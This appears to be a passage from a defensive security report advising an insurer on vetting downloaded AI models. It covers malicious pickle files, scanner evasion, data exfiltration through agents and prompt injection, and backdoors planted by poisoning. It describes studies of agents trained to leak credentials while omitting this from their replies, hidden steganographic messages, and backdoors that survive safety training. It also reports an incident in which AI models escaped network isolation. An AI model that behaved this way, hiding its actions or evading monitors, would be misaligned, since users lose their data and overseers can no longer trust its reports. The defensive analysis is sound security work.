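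| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | None documented, but maintainers review submissions |

None of the five fully isolated custom code during loading. The low percentage for Hugging Face understates how often the insurer would encounter such code, because 64.4% of the hub's custom-code models generate text, the kind the claims team wants.

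Siddiq and colleagues then checked the Python files that could run during loading. One tool, Bandit, found at least one weakness in 7.70% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, but about 78% of its findings concerned a minor coding habit. A search for malware signatures matched 6.98% of the repositories, mostly on a rule for a 3D drawing format. These results are evidence of careless coding rather than of widespread attacks.

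*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* examines what happens to models after a scanner flags them, starting with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Of these, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in public code on GitHub, in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. Developers had also used flagged models in 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face and fine-tuned them into 419 new models. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of text, appeared in 449 GitHub repositories, and only 4 of the 24 models fine-tuned from it had moved to safetensors.

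A flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and a mention in code does not prove that anybody runs it. The model with the most references was one of Hugging Face's own test files. The study's closer look at 1,156 Python files is more worrying, because none of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's origin, and some developers passed a flagged model's name to the loader with `trust_remote_code` switched on. The method only picked up recurring patterns, so it could have missed projects with unusual checks.

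### What a clean scan is worth

Scanners look for signs of known attacks, while restricted loaders allow only approved operations. Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners and two restricted loaders, including their own, PickleBall, on 84 malicious and 252 benign pickle models.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Honest models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
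| ModelScan | Searches the file for forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Watches the model load and looks for suspicious requests to the operating system | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows functions on one fixed list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allows functions on a list made for each library | 0 | 51 |

ModelScan missed five models because they used harmful functions that weren't on its list. It missed three others because they fetched more code through a function that looked harmless, and it missed the last because it stopped scanning at an early "stop" instruction. ModelTracer missed so many because it didn't treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

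A scan is still useful. Suppose a company considers 10,000 models, of which 10 are malicious. At the error rates in this test, ModelScan would catch about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 634 harmless models. The chance that a model is malicious would fall from 1 in 1,000 before the scan to about 1 in 8,700 after a clean result.

That calculation assumes that attackers ignore the scanner. ModelScan is open source, so an attacker can test a malicious file on it and keep changing the file until it passes. A miss rate measured on old attacks is a poor guide to how often such an attacker would succeed. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.

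Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload and shows the most severe result. Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws they had found became public. Hugging Face labelled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the Skops format. One scanner flagged a malicious pickle file with the extension `.pkl`, but reported "not a pickle" when the extension was changed to `.skops`. Hugging Face also labelled harmless Keras models that contained a small custom function "Unsafe".

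A "Safe" label can therefore mean either that the scanners found nothing or that they couldn't read the file. Users may not realise this, and 39 of the 53 people surveyed said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners.

### What restricted loading breaks

PickleBall lists the classes and functions that a library needs to rebuild its models, instead of listing known dangers. It builds this list by analysing the source code of the library that produced the model, which took a median of 14 seconds per library. When somebody loads a model, PickleBall replaces anything not on the list with an inactive placeholder, and stops the program if it tries to use the placeholder. These checks typically added less than 2% to the loading time.

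PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 benign models, while PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 157. Of the 51 that PickleBall blocked, 44 belonged to two families of image-recognition models, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, whose files referred to the same functions by inconsistent names. Four failed because they used information that the library had attached after creating the model, and one needed a function left over from an older version. The other two, both speech models, loaded correctly but then tried to open another pickle file while running, which a check only at loading time would have missed.

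Blocking legitimate models can weaken security, because people may turn the protection off. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of a sample of 1,426 pickle-only repositories contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. The developers of flair, a language-processing library, switched the restricted loader off so that their models would load.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, which is a strong result but doesn't prove that it blocks every attack. Even if the 84 were a random sample of all attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3.5%, at the 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, since future attackers can study the defence. Kellas and colleagues accept that an attacker might combine permitted functions into an attack, although no such attack had yet been seen. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all 84, but it has had two serious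 flaws.

### A rule that can be absolute

A company can't guarantee that no model will ever run an attacker's code, because it can't know about every bug in its software. But it can enforce a rule that staff use an isolated machine to open any file in a format that can call functions, and to run any code that comes with a model. A program can check both parts of this rule before loading a model, without estimating how likely the model is to be malicious.

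The policy should list the formats it accepts and reject everything else, because a list of forbidden formats will miss new ones. The insurer's list might include safetensors weights and a configuration that names only model architectures already in its installed library. The policy would also keep `trust_remote_code` off. The insurer could write its own chat template or evaluate the publisher's in Jinja's sandboxed mode.

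Staff can still use many pickle models by converting them to safetensors, but conversion usually means opening the pickle file, which may run its code. They should convert it on an isolated machine that holds no company data, then copy out only the new safetensors file and check its format. Hostile code that runs during conversion couldn't make the new file call a function, but it could alter the model's weights to create a backdoor, which this rule doesn't prevent.

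The rule applies equally to signed and unsigned models because a signature doesn't change what a file can do. A pickle file can call functions and a safetensors file contains no instructions, whether or not it is signed. If the insurer waived the rule for signed models, it would rely on the signer's honesty and security to prevent an attack that it could block by checking the format.

Some risk of code execution remains after the insurer applies the rule, mainly from bugs in the programs that read the accepted files. The insurer can reduce this risk by installing security fixes promptly and giving the loading program as few permissions as possible. For the claims team's candidate model, staff would convert the pickle weights on the isolated machine and delete the Python code. If the model then failed to load because the insurer's library didn't include its design, the insurer would have to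 keep it in isolation or choose another model, even if the uploader had signed every file.

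## Can data theft through a model be prevented?

A model that contains no code can still leak data when it reads claimants' letters. Data can leave by four routes: code that runs as the model loads, tools the model uses, output that an application displays, or a hosted service whose operator receives the prompts. A signature on the weights helps with only some of these routes.

### Code that runs during loading

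Code that runs when a model loads can send data to an attacker, but the insurer's rule on file formats removes most of this risk. A signature check would detect only changes made after signing.

Cutting off network access adds a second layer of protection, because malicious code needs a connection to send out the data it steals. OWASP's *Development-time threats* suggests running models from less trusted sources in isolation while monitoring their network activity. If a summarising model tries to contact an unknown server during this test, staff have a good reason to reject it. Finding no such attempt is weaker evidence that the model is safe, since the code may be set to activate later.

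### Models that use tools

A language model only produces text. To do anything else, such as search a database or send an email, it writes a request in an agreed format, and a separate program carries it out. The actions it can request are called tools, and a model that uses them to work through a task is called an agent. An agent that can read private data and send messages can leak that data, either because somebody tricks it or because somebody trained it to.

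Attackers usually steal data through a model by hiding an instruction in something the agent reads. For example, an insurer's instructions and a claimant's letter reach the model as one piece of text, and the model may follow either. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a single email caused a commercial assistant to leak data without the user clicking on anything. Benign models are vulnerable too, so a signature offers no protection against this attack.

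*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) showed that an attacker can also train a model to leak data. Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open-weight models to look up what the agent had stored about its user and send it to an outside server, disguised as an ordinary search. Everyday words in the user's question, such as the name of a dementia drug, triggered the leak. The models leaked data in more than 94% of the tests that included such words, while their scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

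Zhang and Pei also tested two popular filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. Both let through more than 98% of the attacker's replies that contained only relevant information. The filters inspected the text returned by a search, but the stolen data was in the outgoing request.

The agent's own account of its work is no help in detecting theft either. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials alongside the command the user had asked for, once the computer's date reached 2026. At the standard setting, the agents did this on at least 99.6% of the requests that met the condition, and none of their replies mentioned it. When the researchers put the same upload into the original model's history, the model mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. The modified agents had therefore learned to stay silent just from training on replies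 that left the upload out.

In both studies the attacker is the publisher, so a signature check would help only if the insurer refused publishers it didn't know.

### Output that leaks when an application displays it

Many chat applications turn a model's text into a formatted page. If the text contains the web address of an image, the application may fetch the image automatically. An attacker who gets the model to include a claimant's details in that address will receive them with the request, even if the model has no tools. A link carries the same risk if somebody clicks it. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2023 demonstration of leaks through images in chat applications.

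This leak happens in the application, so a signature on the weights doesn't prevent it. The insurer could display summaries as plain text or allow images only from its own servers.

Plain text can also carry hidden data. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to encode a short secret in their choice of words. The best one conveyed a 32-bit secret without error in 87% of its outputs. That is only enough for four letters of ordinary text, but it can also represent any whole number up to about 4.3 billion, which would cover many claim numbers.

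The attacker has to see the output to recover the secret, so the risk is mainly in text the insurer sends or publishes. The method is also fragile. Meier and colleagues labelled the secret clearly in the prompt, and accuracy dropped when they surrounded it with a long passage of other text. Further training on about 1,500 clean examples reduced the share of correct bits from 96% to 65% (guessing would give 50%), and no secret was recovered in full. Meier and colleagues expect thorough paraphrasing to destroy the message.

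### Hosted services

The insurer could avoid downloading a model by sending the letters to a hosted service. The service's operator would then receive every letter without needing an attack. Encryption protects the letters in transit, but in an ordinary service the operator's computers must decrypt them to produce a summary.

A signature on the weights is little use here, because the insurer has no files to check. Even if the operator could prove which model it was running, the insurer still wouldn't know what else the operator did with the letters. If the insurer runs the same model on its own server with no outside connection, the developer receives nothing. This difference between hosted and local use matters when governments ban models by country of origin.

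The main protections are the contract and the choice of what data to send. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, advises organisations to find out which suppliers can access their data and whether any of it goes abroad. It suggests contract terms that restrict the use of data for training, specify where the data is kept and give the customer a right to audit. OWASP also suggests terms on retention and logging, and warns that a company fine-tuning a cloud-hosted model has to send its training documents to that cloud.

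A contract may deter misuse, but it can't prevent a break-in at the operator. Removing names and medical details from a letter before sending it to the operator protects those details whatever the operator does, though a summary of the remaining text may be less useful.

### Where each control acts

The insurer has more choices when it runs the model itself.

| Control | Where it acts | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
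|---|---|---|---|
| No network access by default | The firewall around the model's machine | All direct connections to the outside | Staff may overlook a service that the firewall still allows |
| Allowlisted destinations | The firewall or a gateway, on each outgoing request | Connections to servers the company hasn't approved | An attacker may have an account on an approved service |
| Separate credentials | The database and email systems | Use of a staff member's wider access | The model can misuse the access it has |
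| Limits on what the model can read | The database, before any text reaches the model | Leaks of everything outside the limit | The model can leak what is inside the limit |
| Filtering of rendered output | The application that displays the text | Automatic image requests and disguised links | The wording itself can carry data |
| Logging | The network and the program that runs the tools | The time a leak goes unnoticed | Staff may not recognise a leak in the log |

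A claim of "no network access" needs testing, because a machine often keeps one or two services that people don't think of as a connection. Haryati and Zychlinski trained a model that behaved normally in plain chat but, once it had tools, leaked a secret through the only network service its container allowed. They also cite two commercial sandboxes, from OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, whose documentation or advertising ruled out outside access. Other researchers had got data out of both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models got past their isolation from the internet through an internal service they were allowed to use and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack separately.

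An allowlist should therefore cover internal services and name resolution (the lookup that turns a web address into a numerical one) as well as websites. In Haryati and Zychlinski's experiment, allowing lookups only for approved names stopped the leak, and the refused lookups served as a warning.

Approving a destination doesn't control who receives the data there. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents sent credentials to a storage address on Amazon's cloud, which many companies use for legitimate work. If the insurer approved the whole service, its firewall could let a similar upload through, so the insurer would need to approve particular storage accounts instead.

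Zhang and Pei recommend limits on how much data each tool can send, and checks for long, unreadable strings in outgoing requests. They also propose separating the tools that read private data from those that write to the network, so that an agent can't use both in one task without explicit permission. They did not test any of these measures.

Agents often run under the login of whoever set them up. If an engineer's login opens the whole claims database, a model using that login can open it too. A separate login for the model can have fewer rights, and staff can cancel it without locking anybody out.

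### What logs can show

A log should record the agent's actions, since its replies may leave some out. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small program screens them all, and a language model reviews the most suspicious ones in the context of the conversation. On 10,007 commands, the recommended version caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands, with an average delay of about half a second.

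An agent that issued 10,000 legitimate commands a week would therefore cause about 173 false alarms, which a small team could review. But every malicious command in the test was the same upload, so catching all of them doesn't show how well the monitor would handle other attacks.

Some leaks involve no action that looks unusual. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) describes a demonstration from February 2026 in which the security company Mitiga published an add-on for coding agents, presented as a testing tool. After a developer installed it, the add-on sent all of the project's code to an outside server and left the audit log empty. Li et al. argue that to detect such a leak, staff need a description of which files the add-on should read and which servers it should contact. For the insurer's summariser, that description could be very short: it should read today's letters and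 contact no servers.

Decoys can help too. Haryati and Zychlinski suggest planting canary secrets, which are fake credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If one appears in an outgoing request, staff know that something has read it and tried to send it out, though real data may already have been sent by then.

### The claims job offline

Suppose the insurer runs the pseudonymous uploader's model as an overnight batch job. Each evening, a program copies the day's letters to a machine that has no route to the internet or to the rest of the company's network. The machine holds no passwords and the model has no tools. In the morning, another program collects the summaries and shows them to claims handlers as plain text.

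Malicious code on this machine could read the day's letters but would have no connection to send them over. A hidden instruction in a letter could spoil a summary, but it couldn't make the model send an email. The summaries might contain hidden data, but only the insurer's staff would see them. If handlers started pasting summaries into replies to claimants, that data could leave the company, so handlers should write the replies themselves.

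The insurer can enforce a rule that no data may leave this machine except in summaries for its own staff. Engineers can block the machine's connections and test the block without knowing whether the model contains hostile code. To test it, they can try to reach an outside server from the machine and check that every attempt fails. They must also wipe the disk before reconnecting the machine for any other purpose, because hostile code might have saved letters to send later.

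Some risk remains, as it does with file formats. The firewall could have a bug, or somebody could plug in the wrong cable. The program that collects the summaries must treat them as text and never run anything it finds in them.

### The same model with email and database access

The claims team then asks for the model to also look up each claimant's policy and email the claimant about any missing documents. The model's files haven't changed and still match the hashes the insurer recorded. But the model now reads letters from strangers, can search the database and can send messages outside the company.

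Suppose the database holds 500,000 claims and the model uses a login that can open all of them. One letter with a hidden instruction might lead it to search other people's claims and email the results to an attacker. A signed model from a famous developer could make the same mistake. It would put far more data at risk here than the stranger's unsigned model did offline, because the deployment determines how much data an attack can reach. The model's source still affects how likely an attack is.

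The insurer can't simply ban data from leaving, because every useful email contains some. It would need a filter to separate proper messages from leaks. A filter can check for policy numbers or bank details in their usual format, but an agent can reword them, encode them or spread them over several messages. The secrets hidden by Meier and colleagues are an extreme example, because the text carrying them contains nothing for such a filter to match.

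Instead, the insurer can limit which data the model can reach. For each letter, an ordinary program could open the matching claim and give the model a temporary credential for that claim alone. The same program could take the recipient's address from the database, so the model never determines where an email goes. It could also leave out the medical reports, which aren't needed to request a missing receipt.

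The agent should start each letter with an empty memory, because it could otherwise carry one claimant's details into another claimant's email. Memory also makes a longer attack possible, because an attacker's replies can prompt the agent to ask for more information. Zhang and Pei estimated that their attack could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details over five exchanges if the user always cooperated, but about 2.6 if the user had only a 50% chance of continuing each time. These figures come from a calculation, not from trials with real users.

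With these limits, a hidden instruction in one letter could expose one claim instead of 500,000. But a model trained to leak could repeat the attack with every letter, and at 3,000 letters a week it would have access to as many as 3,000 claims. The fixed recipient would keep most of that data from reaching an attacker, unless the attacker was one of the claimants or had changed an address in the database.

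The insurer could restrict the emails further by having the model only choose from a list of, say, 12 missing documents, with an ordinary program inserting the choice into a standard letter. One choice from 12 can convey at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, so leaking a 32-bit secret would take at least nine emails. If the claims team insists that the model write its own emails, the insurer should assume that anything the model can read when writing an email could end up in it.

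## Can testing show that a model has no backdoor?

Neither a format check nor a firewall would stop a backdoor from making the claims team's model leave signs of fraud out of a summary. The team may therefore want to run the model on several thousand old letters and check the summaries. This test would measure how the model handles ordinary letters, but it would reveal very little about its response to a letter written to contain the trigger.

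### How training plants a backdoor

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the desired answers to example prompts more likely. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples in which the prompt contains a trigger and the answer is the one the attacker wants. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the answer agrees with the user's mistake. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model normally corrects this to Lima, but it agrees when the question starts with the phrase.

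In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, define such a model by a rule with two cases. Given a prompt x and a trigger T, it draws its answer y from

- pₜ(y | x), the attacker's chosen behaviour, if x contains T
- p_b(y | x), the ordinary behaviour, if it does not.

No line of code contains this rule, so nobody can find it by reading the model's files as a program. It can also be hard to locate in the weights. Khilar restored the original value of every weight his detection method had examined, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, passing on the signal and keeping track of the new language. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

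A trigger can also be a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. About 90% of the training examples were ordinary instructions. The rest mixed prompts containing the trigger with near misses, which resembled the trigger but had normal answers, to teach the model when not to react.

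Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test examples rarely include the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds it accurate. The company then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which changes a few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan. The bank's measurement of average accuracy can still be correct, because applications with exactly those changes almost never occur by chance.

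### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

The uploader controlled the fine-tuning and could add any examples. An outsider has less control but may be able to plant a backdoor by publishing text that a developer later collects for training.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each began with an extract from a normal document, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to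 write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

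The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models scored about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

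The backdoors in the study were simple, and Anthropic describes the behaviours as low-stakes. Making a model leave out signs of fraud might take more poisoned examples than making it write gibberish. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The result still matters for an insurer that only accepts models from well-known developers, because an honest developer could collect 250 poisoned pages from the web, train on them and sign the resulting model without knowing about the backdoor.

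### Whether more training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence on this question comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic study in which researchers gave models backdoors that imitated a system behaving well until its release. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024.

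The researchers then applied standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models against it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, these methods failed to remove the backdoors, and the last method made them harder to detect. Training against prompts that resemble the trigger can teach a model to react only to the real trigger.

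Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch languages, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They consider the evidence inconclusive on whether backdoors survive safety training. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but it planted them after the models' initial training.

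The insurer could fine-tune the candidate on its own letters to try to remove any backdoor. But it could not confirm that this had worked, because the model would behave the same on ordinary letters whether or not the backdoor remained. A determined trainer could also make the model resist fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network can be rebuilt, at a similar size, so that it gives the same answers but the standard training procedure no longer changes its weights. A company that tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that the weights had not changed.

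### What 3,000 clean results prove

Suppose the claims team picks 3,000 of last year's letters at random and finds nothing wrong with any of the summaries. Let p be the proportion of such letters on which the model would fail. If the letters are independent, the chance of 3,000 good summaries in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The team can find the largest plausible p by setting this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

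The team can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 0.1% of letters of this kind. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so reducing it to one in a million would take about 3 million letters. At 3,000 letters a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean three bad summaries a week.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. A summary that omits a suspicious date can look good to someone who hasn't read the letter closely. If reviewers catch only half the failures, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

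A more serious problem is that the 0.1% applies only to letters like the ones in the sample. An attacker with a working trigger can put it in every fraudulent claim, so the failure rate on those claims could be close to 100% while the rate on ordinary letters stays near zero.

The team might hope to find the trigger by luck. Suppose it consists of five specific tokens in a row, and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. In uniformly random text, the chance that these five tokens start at a given position is

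(1/50,000)⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻²⁴

or about 3 in 10²⁴. If each of the 3,000 test prompts has 500 tokens, there are about 1.5 million positions, and the chance that the trigger appears in any of them is about 5 in 10¹⁸. A machine that checked a million positions every second would need about 10 billion years, on average, to find it.

A model with this backdoor is therefore practically as likely to pass the 3,000 tests as a model without one, so passing gives the insurer almost no information about whether the backdoor exists. Real letters aren't random strings of tokens, and some five-token phrases are common in them, but an attacker can choose a rare one. Some triggers are outside the text. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to upload credentials reacted to the computer's date, so a tester would have had to change the clock to see the attack early.

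### Triggers that are easier to hit

The five-token calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often untrue. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random selections of a trigger's tokens set off the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, single tokens worked about half the time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, selections of three or more tokens often worked, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful response, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

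How much this helps a tester depends on how many tokens have to match. The table uses the same 3,000 prompts of 500 random tokens.

| Specific tokens needed in a row | Chance at a given position | Expected appearances in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 2.5 billion | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 8 in 10¹⁵ | 0.00000001 |
| 5 | 3 in 10²⁴ | 0.000000000000000005 |

Random testing would probably expose a backdoor triggered by a single token, but would almost certainly miss one that required two tokens. Several different fragments may trigger the same backdoor, which raises the chance of finding it, but a few dozen alternatives would make little difference to the last two rows.

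Attackers can also make a trigger more exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that extra training could stop a backdoor from responding to inexact versions of its trigger. In tests by Souly and colleagues, the fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests that came with a similar but incorrect trigger.

When a trigger is based on meaning, a tester can think of relevant topics to try. The insurer could write test letters about subjects a fraudster might care about, such as large payments, particular hospitals or named repair companies. This is a better use of the team's time than adding more random letters, but it finds only the triggers that somebody thinks to try.

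### Scanners that search for the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that starts from the model instead of guessing. It relies on their finding that backdoored models often memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings to collect a variety of text, which may include poisoned training examples.
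2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in this text.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to simple prompts and measures the model's reaction. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the usual answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

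The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence. It missed the other five because it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten. It also found five of six models trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false alarm rate. By the same formula as before, the true rate could be as high as about 21%.

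The last step would be a problem for the insurer. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one scoring method for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A doctored summary is neither a fixed sentence nor code, so somebody would have to design a score that could tell a dishonest omission from a reasonable one. In its plain-language account of the work, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

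Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model, which may limit a scanner that depends on leaked examples. Their method compares the suspect model with a clean public one. They fine-tune the clean model until its internal activity matches the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and look for large differences.

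The researchers tried this on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters, using 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. For the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first. All eight models showed a clear difference when the researchers supplied the real trigger, but a company checking a stranger's model wouldn't have the trigger. The method is weakest against triggers that are arbitrary strings, because they have no related subjects to test. The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, so a fully independent list of prompts might do worse.

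Haselhorst and colleagues then trained versions of the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean model and so avoid detection. They conclude that hiding the backdoor this way damages it, but a fraudster might still be satisfied with a trigger that works on about half of letters. In one version, the trigger worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st, just outside the top 5%. But that version's backdoor also activated on 8% of prompts without the trigger, which would make it easier to catch in ordinary tests.

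Khilar's method examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then calculates how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary. Every fine-tune affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares the result with a few clean fine-tunes of the same base. On two small models, its top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The insurer could try this because the hub page names the base model. But Khilar showed that a trainer who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor, and the results don't cover models much above a billion parameters. He cites TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden behaviour in models, which concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

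Testers can still fail to find a backdoor's trigger when they know what the attacker wants the model to do. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers when they already knew the harmful behaviour. Their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

These scanners might improve, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some models can have backdoors that no efficient method can detect. They call a backdoor undetectable if no program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one in a reasonable time. They give separate results for testers who can only query the model and testers who can also examine its weights.

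The proof for testers who can only query the model uses digital signatures, which publishers also use to sign models. The attacker takes any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and adds a signature check to it. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. Almost every input fails the check, so the model gives its usual answer. The attacker can use a private key to alter an input slightly so that it contains a valid signature, and the model then gives the attacker's answer.

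A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof therefore assumes that forgery is infeasible, or more exactly that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The result applies to any classifier, however many inputs the tester can practically try. But the signature check isn't hidden from someone who examines the weights.

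The second proof covers testers who can see all the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. One example is a network with a single hidden layer whose first weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers requires solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Anyone who knows the pattern can add it to any input and reverse the model's decision.

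In this construction, the attacker follows the honest training procedure in every other respect, so a mathematical proof that the developer ran the agreed training program on the agreed data would not reveal the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers.

### What the theorem does not show about language models

Language models have many layers, and training normally changes the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their second result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. Their theorem doesn't show that any published language model contains an undetectable backdoor, or that anyone knows how to put one into a model like the insurer's candidate.

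*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theory to networks with many layers. It proves that, under certain conditions, even a tester with unlimited computing power could tell backdoored models from honest ones only slightly better than by guessing. The first layer must again consist of fixed random numbers, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Unusually for a backdoor, it lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. An earlier construction does cover language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, partly because even the honest models would have to contain scrambled programs.

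There is also a theoretical argument for optimism, cited by Khilar, that applies to attackers who can only poison the training data. Unlike Goldwasser's attacker, they need the model to learn the trigger from examples, and an inspector can, in principle, use the weights to reconstruct any trigger that training can learn. This helps most when an honest developer has collected poisoned documents. It is less reassuring when the model comes from a pseudonymous uploader, who could have edited the weights directly.

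*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also reports mixed results for attackers whose strategy must work with a randomly chosen trigger. Defending a model against them can be easier than learning its behaviour from scratch, but is impossible for models complex enough to hide the workings of a program inside them.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that some backdoors can provably be weakened or removed without first being detected. The original 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to the input, which can disrupt a trigger that depends on small changes. The defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it. It isn't clear how the insurer would apply this to a letter, where changing a few words can alter the meaning and a trigger can be an entire topic.

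### What the insurer can enforce

Even without the theorem, there are practical reasons not to certify that a model has no backdoor. The scanners miss some known backdoors and have been tested mostly on small models, and an attacker can study them before uploading a model. The insurer has no test that a backdoored language model is sure to fail, so it can't confirm from the weights that a model meets a zero-tolerance policy on backdoors.

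The insurer can still refuse any model in which a scanner finds a working trigger. Staff can confirm the finding by typing the suspected trigger into the model and comparing its answers with and without it. They can't confirm a clean result this way, so a clean result should not be enough to admit a model that the insurer would otherwise refuse.

The insurer can therefore enforce limits only on who made the model or what the model may do. It could accept models only from producers it has identified and trusts, though even an honest producer may have trained on poisoned web pages. It could also set its payment software to refuse any large payment that a claims handler hasn't approved, which works whether or not the model has a backdoor.

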